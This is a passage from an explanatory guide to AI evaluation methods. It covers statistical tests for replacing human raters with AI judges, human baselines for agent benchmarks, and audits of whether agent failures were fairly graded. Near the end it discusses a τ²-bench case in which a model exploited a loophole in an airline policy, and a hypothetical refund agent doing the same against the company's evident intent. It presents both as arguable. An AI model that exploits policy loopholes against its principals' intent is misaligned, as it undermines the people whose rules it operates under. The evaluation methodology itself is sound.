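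The political statements also show that replacing one rater can have little effect in a large group. Replacing one of the 43 raters with random labels lowered alpha only from 0.098 to 0.090. The random labels failed the test, but that drop was well within the average margin of 0.034. The test's formula also treats each resample of the data as a new observation, so more resampling can lower the p-value without any new labels, as tended to happen with the film ratings.

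Whether to penalise a judge for raising agreement depends on what the labels are for. If a company wants to know how much customers' reactions to a message would vary, a judge that always gives the most popular reaction hides that variation. If the company wants to know whether refunds followed the policy, greater consistency is usually welcome.

### AltRA-Test, step by step

Both of these tests need the same raters to label many of the same items. Crowdsourcing projects often can't provide that, because each worker labels only a few items. Omar and colleagues, who include all three developers of the alternative annotator test, designed AltRA-Test for such cases. It needs at least three human labels per item, but it doesn't matter who gave them.

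The procedure has six steps:

1. Draw a random sample of items from the labelled set, as large as the set itself. Items go back after each draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. For each item drawn, pick three of its human labels at random.
3. Copy these three labels and replace one of them, chosen at random, with the judge's label.
4. Calculate alpha across all the items for the human labels, and again for the mixed labels.
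5. Subtract the human alpha from the mixed alpha, and add the margin.
6. Repeat the first five steps several hundred times. The judge passes if the result is above zero in at least 95% of the repetitions.

The margin depends on how much the raters disagree:

margin = c × (1 − human alpha)

Omar and colleagues recommend c = 0.1. If human alpha is 0.60, the margin is 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.04, so the mixed alpha has to stay above 0.56. The judge passes if the drop is smaller than the margin in at least 95% of the repetitions. Even if the mixed alpha averages 0.58, the judge fails if the results vary too much to meet that threshold. Using more items reduces this variation.

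AltRA-Test rejects a judge that passes every answer, because alpha corrects for chance. In the example with three experts who each fail 10 answers, human alpha is about 0.45. Replacing one label in three with an automatic pass lowers alpha to about 0.20, and this drop of about 0.25 is far larger than the margin of 0.055.

A 10% increase in disagreement sounds strict, but it applies to all three labels together. Only two of the three pairs of labels include the judge, so the judge itself can disagree with the raters up to 15% more than they disagree with each other. The simple model from earlier, in which half of the answers are bad and everyone makes independent mistakes, shows what that means for accuracy:

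| Human alpha | Margin | A rater's mistakes per 100 answers | Most mistakes a judge can make within the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| 0.60 | 0.04 | 11.3 | 15.1 |
| 0.40 | 0.06 | 18.4 | 25.5 |
| 0.20 | 0.08 | 27.6 | 41.1 |

To count as a replacement, a judge has to be almost as accurate as the raters when they are consistent, but it can be much less accurate than they are when they are inconsistent. A team that finds the last column unacceptable can choose a smaller c, which requires more items, or improve the rubric and the raters before testing any judge.

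Omar and colleagues chose c = 0.1 using simulations in which they knew the right labels. With 200 items, judges that were more accurate than the raters passed 98% of the time, and less accurate judges passed about 1% of the time. With 100 items, the more accurate judges passed 88% of the time. At any given rate of wrongly accepted judges, AltRA-Test accepted more good judges than the alternative annotator test or a one-sided version of the Statistical Turing Test did.

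These simulations mostly used four possible labels. With only two, such as pass and fail, a judge better than the raters passed the test 82% of the time with 200 items. The refund company should therefore plan for more than 200 answers. It also needs a third expert to label each answer, since two aren't enough.

### How often judges pass

Omar and colleagues then tested 18 models on 20 real datasets of text, images, audio and video. Not every model could handle every format, so they tested 201 pairs of a judge and a dataset. With the default prompt, which tells the model to reason before answering, judges passed in 71 pairs, or 35%. When each judge used the prompting method that worked best for it on each dataset, judges passed in 95 pairs, or 47%.

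The second figure is probably too generous. Trying up to five prompting methods on the same items gives a judge up to five chances to pass by luck, so a team should choose its prompt before the test, using different outputs.

In 49 of the 71 passes with the default prompt, alpha was higher with the judge than without it, meaning that the judge agreed with the group more than another person from the same pool would have. In four other cases, the judge failed even though alpha stayed the same or rose, because the result was too uncertain.

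Whether a judge passed depended more on the dataset than on the judge. Every text model passed at working out star ratings from restaurant reviews. No model passed at rating how persuasive an argument was, how severe hate speech was, how lonely a writer seemed, or how well a caption described a photograph. On loneliness, the human raters' alpha was 0.90, and with the default prompt even the best judge lowered it to 0.61.

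Eleven of the 18 models were small, open-weight models with at most 14 billion parameters, and none of the 18 was as strong as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. The overall pass rate is therefore weak evidence about the best judges now available. Even among the models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompting method, while the two smallest Llama and Gemma text models each passed on two.

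Among judges that passed with 300 items, the median number needed to pass was 111. That figure leaves out judges that failed with 300 items, some of which might have passed with more. Because a good judge can need more than 100 items to pass, a team whose judge narrowly fails with 100 should label more before rejecting it.

One dataset made it possible to check the verdicts against known answers. CIFAR-10H consists of small photographs that many people sorted into ten categories, such as cats and trucks, and each photograph also has an original label that can serve as the correct answer. The average person was right 94% of the time. Ten models, each with several prompting methods, gave 45 combinations:

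| | At least as accurate as the average person | Less accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 8 | 0 |
| Failed | 1 | 36 |

This strongly supports the test for tasks of this kind. However, the 45 combinations come from only ten models, and sorting photographs has clear answers that people mostly agree on. The result doesn't show that the test works as well for judging whether a message is persuasive.

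On more subjective tasks, whether a judge passes can depend on which test is used. Nine datasets also met the requirements of the alternative annotator test, and with a margin of 0.1 its results matched those of AltRA-Test in 68 of 94 cases. On a dataset about irony, nine judges passed AltRA-Test and none passed the other test. On one about the safety of chatbot conversations, four passed AltRA-Test and nine passed the other. Nobody knows the right answers for these datasets, so there is no way to tell which test was correct. A team could get a favorable result by running both tests and reporting only the one its judge passed.

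### When people barely agree

A replacement test compares a judge with the raters a team has. If those raters label almost at random, a judge that labels at random is a fair replacement for one of them. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, random judges never passed AltRA-Test when the human raters' agreement, measured by alpha, was between 0.1 and 0.2. They passed in 6 to 12% of runs when alpha was between 0.05 and 0.1, and in 62 to 92% when it was below 0.05.

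This follows from the formula for the margin. When human alpha is 0.05, the margin is 0.095, so alpha could fall to zero and the drop would still be within the margin. By the same formula, a random judge that uses each label as often as people do would pass with enough items whenever human alpha is below about 0.13. Omar and colleagues advise using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2.

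Five of their own 20 datasets had an alpha well below that. In four of them, people chose between two generated images, web pages, videos or voices, and in the fifth they rated the quality of synthetic speech. If a judge passes on such data, it means only that replacing a person with the judge would change little. Both datasets in the Statistical Turing Test experiment were also below 0.2, though the film ratings were only just below it.

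A judge usually fails the alternative annotator test when the remaining raters contradict each other, because it is then hard to show that anyone matches them well. A judge can still pass against very weak raters, and Calderon and colleagues warn that someone could recruit such raters on purpose. They want every report of a pass to include the raters' agreement and details of who they were. When agreement is low, they recommend a margin below 0.1 and more items.

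High agreement has a blind spot too, because no replacement test can detect mistakes that the judge shares with all the raters.

### When raters have different views

Raters may also disagree because they hold different views, in which case AltRA-Test favours the majority. Omar and colleagues simulated a larger and a smaller group of raters, each with its own idea of the right label. Judges that followed the larger group often passed, sometimes even when they made more mistakes than the human raters. When the larger group made up most of the raters, judges that followed the smaller one rarely passed, however accurately they reflected its views. The alternative annotator test also favours the majority, because when it scores categories, the ideal judge always gives the majority's verdict.

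For a refund policy, the company may want a judge that agrees with most raters. But suppose three raters in ten find a reply insulting and the other seven think it is fine. A judge that calls it fine agrees with the majority, and the company could still lose many customers. If the three all come from the same region or age group, the company can learn from their verdicts who will object.

If a team knows which group each rater belongs to, it can run the test separately within each group. Omar and colleagues did this with the chatbot safety dataset, which 123 people had labelled. Four judges passed when all the raters were pooled, but only Gemma 3 12B also passed in all 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed only among Latinx raters, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed among them and in two other groups.

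These failures were narrow, and running 13 tests per judge makes a failure by chance more likely. Latinx raters also agreed with each other more than any other group did, which made their margin the smallest. In eight of the 13 groups, human alpha was below the recommended 0.2, so some of the passes mean little. The results justify collecting more labels from Latinx raters, but they aren't enough to conclude that the three judges misjudge what those raters consider unsafe.

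A team without group labels can use an equivalence version of AltRA-Test, in which a judge also fails if it raises alpha by more than the margin. This prevents a judge from passing by smoothing away differences between people, but the test needs far more data. In simulations with a slightly larger margin, a judge exactly as accurate as the raters passed 7% of the time with 100 items, 36% with 200 and 52% with 300. A failure may therefore mean the judge is worse than people, the judge is more consistent than people, or the team has too few labels.

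A single verdict can't represent a divided group in either version. If 30% of raters would fail a reply, a judge that gives one label can match only the 30% or the 70%. The team could instead have the judge estimate what share of people would fail each reply, and compare that with the share of raters who did. Omar and colleagues leave this kind of test for future work. It would need many raters per item, because with three, the share can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%.

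Before a team requires an AI judge to reproduce the variation between human raters, it should check that the raters keep their verdicts when they look at the same items again.

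## Setting a human baseline for an agent's work

Suppose the refund agent passes 78 of 100 test conversations with simulated customers, and the support staff pass an average of 74 of the same conversations. A different choice of staff, tools or grader could easily change the staff's score by more than the agent's 4-point lead, so the team should settle these choices before it sees the agent's score.

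### Which people, and how many

Say five employees pass 62, 70, 74, 80 and 84 of the conversations. The *average* baseline is 74, which the agent beats. An *expert* baseline includes only people who meet a standard fixed in advance. If the company requires five years' experience and only the top two scorers have it, the expert baseline is their average, 82, and the agent falls short. A *best-of-group* baseline is the top score, 84. It can also mean the number of conversations that at least one of the five passed, which might be 97.

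The average is the right comparison if the agent will handle conversations that would otherwise go to whoever is free, and the expert baseline is better if they would otherwise go to senior staff. The 97 mainly shows that nearly all the conversations can be passed. Comparing it with a single attempt by the agent would be unfair, because the five people had five attempts between them.

Picking the top scorer after seeing the results also overstates how well people perform. If all five had the same true pass rate of 74%, the best of their five scores could average about 79% through luck. The company can avoid this by giving the top scorer 100 new conversations and using the second score.

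Five people are too few for a precise average. The 95% confidence interval for the average score of staff like these runs from about 63 to 85, which includes the agent's 78. Doubling the number of conversations would barely narrow the interval, because most of the spread comes from differences between people. Ten people with the same spread would give a margin of about ±6 points instead of ±11.

Familiarity with the job matters as much as skill. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average but, like new hires, know little about the particular project. Someone who already knew the project would probably be faster. If an agent handles refunds, comparing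 it with contractors who first read the refund policy that morning would make it look better than comparing it with the regular staff.

Evaluators sometimes save money by taking the human baseline from finished work instead of having people do the tasks. But finished work has usually been selected in some way. If a company used only past conversations that ended well, its staff would get a perfect score because the failed conversations had been left out.

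### Tools, time, pay and feedback

In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much test conditions can change people's scores. They took 960 questions about images from ten benchmarks and reduced each to two possible answers. People who saw the image for 80 milliseconds before seeing the question were right 66.9% of the time. When people read the question first and looked at the image for as long as they liked, they were right 81.0% of the time. On one benchmark the difference was 24 points.

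Of the 20 models that answered the same questions, 13 beat the people who had 80 milliseconds to look, and only 6 beat the people who took their time. Staff reading a complaint would have much longer than 80 milliseconds, but the experiment shows that the time an evaluator gives people can change whether they outperform a model on the same questions.

Tools also had a large effect. On V\*, a benchmark about small details in large images, even the people who took their time scored 60.6%, where guessing would give 50%. The benchmark's published human score is 98.95%, but that was on the full set and in its original format. Kang and colleagues suggest that some details may have been impossible to make out on a fixed-size screen without zooming. A similar mismatch would arise at the refund company if the agent could search the order database while the staff worked from a printout.

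Time limits and pay affect how hard people try. METR asks its contractors to finish as quickly as possible, which suits a measurement of speed but could reduce accuracy in a comparison of quality. A flat fee per task rewards people for stopping early, and an hourly wage doesn't reward them for hurrying. A bonus for each conversation passed gives people a reason to check their work.

Human baselines are expensive to set for long tasks. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require at least 3,200 hours of work and easily cost more than a million dollars, excluding the cost of designing the tasks.

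People at work also get feedback. An employee who misreads a complaint will often hear about it from the customer and correct the mistake. The comparison favours people if the baseline includes such corrections while the agent gets only one attempt, and it favours the agent if the agent can have its work checked by an automated critic while the staff have nobody to ask.

### Who scores the work

The same grader should score the agent's work and the human's, without knowing who did it. This can require redesigning the grader. In the refund example, the code checks whether the agent called three particular tools, but a person who issues a refund by clicking a button makes no tool calls, and so would fail the check despite doing the job correctly. Checking whether the refund exists in the database works for both.

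A judge that scores politeness might rate a language model's polished paragraphs above a busy employee's short messages. The team can check for this bias by having human raters score a sample of conversations from each side. If the judge scores the agent 3 points too high and the staff 3 points too low, the agent's 4-point lead in the example is really a 2-point deficit.

### What published baselines leave out

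Kang and colleagues also read 101 papers that introduced benchmarks of questions about images. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and 28 of those didn't report how many people took part. One paper stated a time limit and one gave the screen resolution. Kang and colleagues point out that the studies may still have been careful, but nobody can now reconstruct what the participants were asked to do.

In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) drew on measurement theory and research on AI evaluation to write a checklist for designing, running and reporting human baselines. They applied it to 115 baselines and concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and AI reliably. Many claims of "super-human" performance rest on such baselines.

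Other standards list much the same details. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), written for evaluations of chemical and biological risk, calls for the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the testing conditions, and any important differences between the human and AI tests. A report that calls its baseline "expert" should name the field of expertise. If there is no baseline, the report should explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical. *BetterBench* (2024), a scoring scheme for benchmarks, gives 15 points for a human score with an explanation of how it was obtained, and 10 for a score without one. Ten points seems generous for an unexplained score, given how much the conditions changed people's accuracy in *HumanVQA*.

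### When maintainers reviewed merged code again

In March 2026, METR published a study that measured its human standard instead of assuming it was 100%. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An agent writes a patch, a change to the code meant to fix the problem, and automated tests check whether it works. METR wanted to know whether the projects' maintainers, who decide which patches to accept, would agree with the test results.

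Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also reviewed 47 patches by people that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers knew that some patches came from people, but not which ones. They accepted each patch or requested changes, as they would in their normal work.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. Most of the rejected ones were probably close, since the maintainers rated the human patches as 90% of the way to acceptable on average. A model whose patches were as good as merged human code should also have about 68% of them accepted, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted score of 50%.

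After this adjustment, maintainers' acceptance rates were still 24.2 percentage points below the automated tests' pass rates on average, compared with 34.9 points without it. The maintainers rejected some patches for poor style and others because they broke other code or didn't solve the problem. Patches of the last two kinds seem to have passed the tests wrongly, and such errors can distort a whole benchmark's scores.

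METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each had one attempt, while human developers usually revise their code after a reviewer comments, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The review was somewhat artificial, because the maintainers couldn't run their usual automated checks, the problems were old, and they may have recognised some of the human patches. They also didn't review most of the patches that failed the tests, which METR counted as rejected. In a small check, the tests had wrongly rejected a patch for one of 27 problems. All five models are now more than a year old, so the results are weak evidence of the quality of the latest agents' code.

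### How far to trust the adjustment

Maintainers accepted 68% of the 47 human patches they reviewed, but with so few patches, that rate has a margin of error of about ±13 points. METR's confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty. An agent's raw score is divided by the human rate, so a raw score of 34% becomes 42% if the true rate is 81%, and 62% if it is 55%. To save time, METR had the maintainers review a random half of the 95 human patches. Reviewing all of them would have reduced the margin to about ±9 points.

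The main finding holds despite this uncertainty. The two average gaps imply that the tests passed about 58% of the AI patches and that maintainers accepted about 23%. Within the human baseline's margin of error, the adjusted gap ranges from about 16 to 30 points. The gap would disappear only if maintainers accepted as few as 39% of merged human patches, far outside that margin.

The small number of maintainers is a bigger concern than the number of patches. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had only one reviewer, so pytest's large gap could reflect the project, the AI patches or a strict reviewer.

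Dividing by 68% also assumes that maintainers reject good patches equally often whoever wrote them, and never accept bad ones. Suppose they recognise the style of AI code and accept only 58% of the good AI patches. A raw score of 34% would then mean that 59% of the model's patches were good, rather than 50%. If they instead accept 68% of good patches and 10% of bad ones, the same raw score means that 41% were good. To estimate how often maintainers accept bad patches, METR would need to include human patches that the projects had rejected, with the flaws still in them.

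Using merged patches also sets a high bar. Each had already passed review, often after revisions, and the sample excludes failed human attempts. An adjusted score of 50% therefore doesn't mean that a model succeeds half as often as a human developer given the same problem.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) also uses finished human work as its standard. The benchmark has 240 freelance projects, such as product designs, animations and floor plans. Most come from freelancers who sold the researchers samples of their past work, together with the client's brief and files. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent gets the same brief and files, and three people compare its work with the freelancer's. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which at least two of them judge that the agent's work meets the brief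 as well as the freelancer's does and that a reasonable client would accept it.

In October 2025 the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published in July 2026, reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the page for the model released that November, reports 41.3% for the new model, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. With 240 projects, the margin of error on 41.3% is about ±6 points, so the lead is far too large to be due to chance.

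A second freelancer of equal skill who did every project wouldn't score 100%, so 41.3% shouldn't be read as 41% of the way to human performance. If the evaluators always preferred one version, the second freelancer would score 50% on average. If they called half of the pairs equal, the score would be 75%. The real figure can't be calculated from the index because each project has only one human version. The freelancers also presumably chose samples they were proud of, which would make the standard harder to match than their everyday work.

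The evaluators know which version is the human's, because they use it as the reference. That could lead them to look harder for flaws in the agent's version, or to forgive differences they expected to see. They spent an average of 11.4 minutes assessing work that typically took many hours to produce. Mazeika and colleagues report that the evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but nearly all the agents' work was failing then. Two evaluators who each passed a random 4% of the work would agree 92% of the time. Now that the best agent passes about two projects in five, there are probably many more close calls, and Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as agents produced more complex work.

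The human baseline has stayed fixed while the agents' working conditions have improved. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a budget of $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. It also added a second agent that criticised the work and sent it back for revision. These are reasonable ways to find out what an agent can do, but some of the increase since 2025 comes from the setup rather than the models.

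The grader can matter even more. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it to match people's verdicts on earlier models. Its verdicts on GPT-5.5 produced an automation rate of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human evaluators. The judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order, but like the GDPval grader, it couldn't replace human experts. An automation rate from a judge like this can't be compared with one from human evaluators.

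### Time horizons

METR's *time horizons* use people's working time as the standard. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time. METR times people on each task, runs the model on it several times, and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. A 27-hour time horizon means that the model has a 50% success rate on tasks that take people 27 hours. It doesn't mean that the model works alone for that long, since agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Nor does it mean that the model matches people on tasks of that length, because the definition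 doesn't depend on how often people succeed.

METR measures the length of most tasks as the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. If three people finish a task in one, two and four hours, its length is two hours. It is still two hours if a fourth person gives up after eight, although the task was evidently harder than that for one person in four. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from November 2026, found that taking failed attempts into account raises models' time horizons by 28 to 47%. An error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much more trustworthy than any single horizon.

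The longest tasks have the weakest human data. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and relied on estimates for the rest. Comparisons between models and people can depend heavily on these tasks. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* estimates the task length at which a model stops succeeding as often as people do, which gives the absurd figure in its title for Claude Opus 4.5. That figure drops to 35.9 minutes if properly motivated people could do about twice as well as METR's contractors on the longest tasks. Even so, the estimated date at which models reach human level moves only from early to late 2026.

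Human time is also an uneven measure of how hard a task is for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found, across 228 tasks and 26 models, that tasks that take a person 2 minutes were nearly as hard for models as tasks that take 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse on projects that had taken freelancers longer, so it doesn't report time horizons for that benchmark.

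The grader affects time horizons too. In its study of maintainers, METR calculated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes when graded by automated tests and about 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers.

### Once agents pass the baseline

Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. Even after agents pass it, a human baseline shows that people can do the tasks and provides a familiar reference point for later scores. But it can't show how much better agents are than people in general, because other people, or the same people with more time, might have scored higher.

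Comparing results task by task becomes more useful at this stage. In *HumanVQA*, each of the 20 models correctly answered at least 32 questions that most people got wrong, though most of the models scored below people overall. An agent that scores above people overall can likewise fail tasks that they pass. If the refund agent passes 90 conversations and the staff average 74, but the agent fails 6 that all five staff members passed, those 6 are worth reading first. They may show a weakness that customers will notice at once.

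The team can also raise the standard, most simply by letting people use AI. Support staff in 2026 are likely to have an AI assistant open, so a baseline without one may not reflect how the job is now done. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) goes further and compares people who use different models. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of working time to make a program for training a model run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot with a single task, but the method can be used even when agents outperform unaided people, as long as people still contribute something.

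Another option is to judge agents by what an employer would accept. The research group Epoch AI tested models on work its staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects, and applied the standards it expects of employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the scoring rubric. A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that neither these two newer models nor four others met the employee standard. An employer that uses such a standard should mix some of its own staff's work in with the agents' and have it all scored blind. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the code their own projects had accepted, so an employer may also find that some of its staff's work fails the standard.

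People also remain ahead on some work that is hard to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks from METR's November update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Both results depend on human judgments of quality, so it would help to know how often METR's staff agreed with each other and how many evaluations designed by their own colleagues they would have considered useful.

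## Reading a transcript to decide whether a failure was fair

The refund agent in the last example failed 22 of its 100 test conversations. Somebody should read those 22 transcripts before anyone tries to improve the agent, because it may have done the job in some of them and been failed by a faulty grader. Anthropic's criterion is that failures should seem fair, which means it is clear what the agent got wrong and why.

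A failure can seem fair when it isn't. Suppose whoever built a test never put an order in the database. The transcript would show the agent searching for the order, not finding it and giving up, which would look like the agent's mistake. Readers need to ask more specific questions than whether a failure seems fair.

### Four questions about a failed trial

- *Did the task state everything the grader checked, or could the agent have found it out?* A refund limit of 100 doesn't have to be in the agent's instructions if it is in a policy document that the agent can search. If it exists only in a manager's head, failing the agent for breaking it is unfair.
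- *Could a competent person have passed with the same information and tools?* The person to imagine is a new member of the support staff, not the author of the task, who already knows the answer. Real evidence is better than imagination. Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution for each task, a known output that passes every grader. It also treats a pass rate of 0% over many trials by a leading model as a likely sign of a broken task.
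- *Would two experts, reading separately, give the same verdict?* If one would pass the trial and the other would fail it, the task is probably ambiguous, and the agent may have chosen a reasonable reading that the grader's author didn't have in mind.
- *Does the final state satisfy the request?* What usually matters is whether the right refund is in the database, whichever tools the agent used. The route matters only if the task restricted it, for example by requiring the agent to verify the customer's identity first.

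### From the task to a label

The order of reading affects the verdict. Someone who already knows that a trial failed will look for the agent's mistake, and a transcript of 200 messages nearly always contains one, even when the agent succeeded. A safer procedure leaves the score until late:

1. Read the task and everything else the agent could see, and write down what would count as success.
2. Look at the final state and decide whether it meets that description, before reading the agent's own account of what it did.
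3. Look at the grader's verdict and find out exactly which check the trial failed.
4. Label the trial a genuine failure, a wrong fail, a broken task or unclear.
5. If it is a genuine failure, find the earliest decisive error.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses these four labels and the same rule of diagnosing only genuine failures. Its "unclear" label means the record has too little evidence to decide. Without that label, readers would have to guess, and nobody could tell their guesses from their findings.

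"Wrong fail" and "broken task" can overlap. If a customer is owed 140 and the grading code accepts nothing above 100, an agent that pays 140 has done the job, but no agent can pass the task honestly. A simple rule is to label the trial "wrong fail" if the agent did what the task asked, and "broken task" if a fault in the task stopped it from doing so. Either way, the task goes on the repair list.

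The earliest decisive error is often less obvious than a later one. Suppose the agent searches for a customer by surname, opens the account of someone else with the same name, finds no recent order, and argues with the customer about whether the order exists. The argument stands out, but the earliest decisive error was opening the wrong account, and a politer agent would still have made that error. An earlier mistake that the agent corrected, such as misspelling the surname, isn't decisive, because the trial could still have succeeded.

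Dong and colleagues sort decisive errors into planning, execution and checking. The same behaviour can belong to different groups. For example, an agent that repeats itself has a planning problem if it can't find another approach, but a checking problem if its plan is workable and it doesn't detect that its clicks have no effect.

Attributing failure on a broken task to the agent would be misleading. An agent that spends 40 steps trying to get past a dead web page looks as if it can't plan, and its developers might spend weeks trying to fix a fault it doesn't have.

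### Four cases

*CORE-Bench* tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from the papers' code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% at first. An Anthropic researcher then found several faults, including a grader that rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991. Unless the question asked for six decimal places, 96.12 should have passed.

*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (December 2025), by the benchmark's developers, explains how such faults arose. They had run each task three times by hand and accepted any answer within a range calculated from the three results. When all three runs gave the same number, the range had no width, so the grader penalised even tiny differences. Some task instructions were also vague enough that agents could follow them sensibly and still fail.

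Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95% after the fixes and a switch to a less constrained scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it as an agent. The new scaffold alone raised the score to 78%, about two-thirds of the total rise. Marking eight answers correct by hand and dropping one task whose data had disappeared from the web raised it to 95%. An agent is a model and a scaffold working together, so failures under the old scaffold were failures of the agent, but they were poor evidence of what the model could do.

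When the developers built CORE-Bench, the best agents scored about 20%, and their many genuine failures made grading errors hard to spot. When Opus 4.5 later scored 78%, flaws in the benchmark caused roughly four in five of its failures. A high score is therefore a reason to read more of the failures.

Several METR tasks asked agents to improve a result until it reached a stated threshold, but the grader required them to exceed it. If a task asks for a score of 90 and only scores above 90 pass, an agent that stops at 90 has followed the instruction, so this too is a wrong fail. Fixing the grader may take only one character of code, but the error affected comparisons between models because those that followed the instruction scored worse than those that ignored it.

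An audit of *Terminal-Bench*, which tests agents on technical jobs such as building an operating system's core from source, found that an agent can write a perfect script and still fail. This happens when the task doesn't say where to save the script but the tests check only one place. A competent person would have asked where to put it. The failure is unfair unless the agent could have found the location, for instance from a note in the project's files. Some agents will save the script in the right place by luck, so a few passes don't prove that the task is fair.

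In the fourth case, it is arguable whether the failure was fair. In *τ²-bench*, a language model plays a customer, and the agent has to help the customer while following a company's written policy. Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy while handling a flight booking. It failed the evaluation as written, but Anthropic considers its solution better for the customer.

A similar case could arise with refunds. Suppose the policy forbids refunds on sale items but lets customers exchange them for full-price items, which they can then return for a refund. An agent gets a customer's money back by suggesting an exchange followed by a return. In the agent's favour, the policy permits each step, and the grader rejects the result only because the grader's author didn't notice the loophole. But the company obviously meant sale items to be final, and an employee who taught customers this trick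 might get a warning. The customer's interests aren't the only ones that count, and Anthropic, which made the model, isn't a neutral reader of the transcript.

Two experienced managers could read the whole transcript of this trial and still disagree about it. The right label is "unclear", with a note that the problem is in the policy, not the transcript. Before using the task again, the company should either close the loophole or accept both outcomes.

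### An audit of 150 failed trials

In July 2026, Dong and colleagues read the transcripts of 150 trials that five benchmarks had scored as failures, to decide whether each failure was fair. The trials came from public records of computer-use agents, which operate websites and desktop programs through the same screens and buttons people use. They sampled the trials at random, balancing them across agents and, for the desktop tasks, across applications.

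GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model each read all 150 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, actions and screenshots. Two groups of people then read 104 of the transcripts without seeing the models' labels or each other's. The models had differed in some way on 74 of these and agreed on the other 30. If both human groups gave the same label, that became the final one. If they differed, the majority label was used. The 46 transcripts that people didn't read kept the label the two models shared.

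The audit found that 23 of the 150 fail verdicts were wrong (15.3%, 95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). That total combines wrong fails, which made up 10.7% of the 150 verdicts (6.7% to 16.6%), and broken tasks, which made up 4.7% (2.3% to 9.3%). Another 3.3% were unclear.

| Benchmark | What the grader checks | Wrong verdicts | Wrong fails | Broken tasks | Unclear | Genuine failures | Trials |
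|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Final state of a desktop computer | 17.5% | 8 | 2 | 0 | 47 | 57 |
| WebArena | Answers, addresses and page contents on test websites | 21.7% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 23 |
| VisualWebArena | The same, plus images | 13.0% | 3 | 0 | 2 | 18 | 23 |
| WorkArena | Records in business software | 0% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 23 | 24 |
| AssistantBench | Answers to questions about the live web | 21.7% | 0 | 5 | 2 | 16 | 23 |
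| All five | | 15.3% | 16 | 7 | 5 | 122 | 150 |

WebArena and AssistantBench had the same share of wrong verdicts for different reasons. On WebArena, the graders matched answers too rigidly. One agent failed even though it correctly listed which of the top ten posts on a books forum recommended a single book. There were five. On AssistantBench, agents had trouble accessing live websites. One agent looking for a place to eat got an error from one search engine and then a CAPTCHA from another. OSWorld had both kinds of problem. Its graders missed valid alternative solutions, and one task was to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data.

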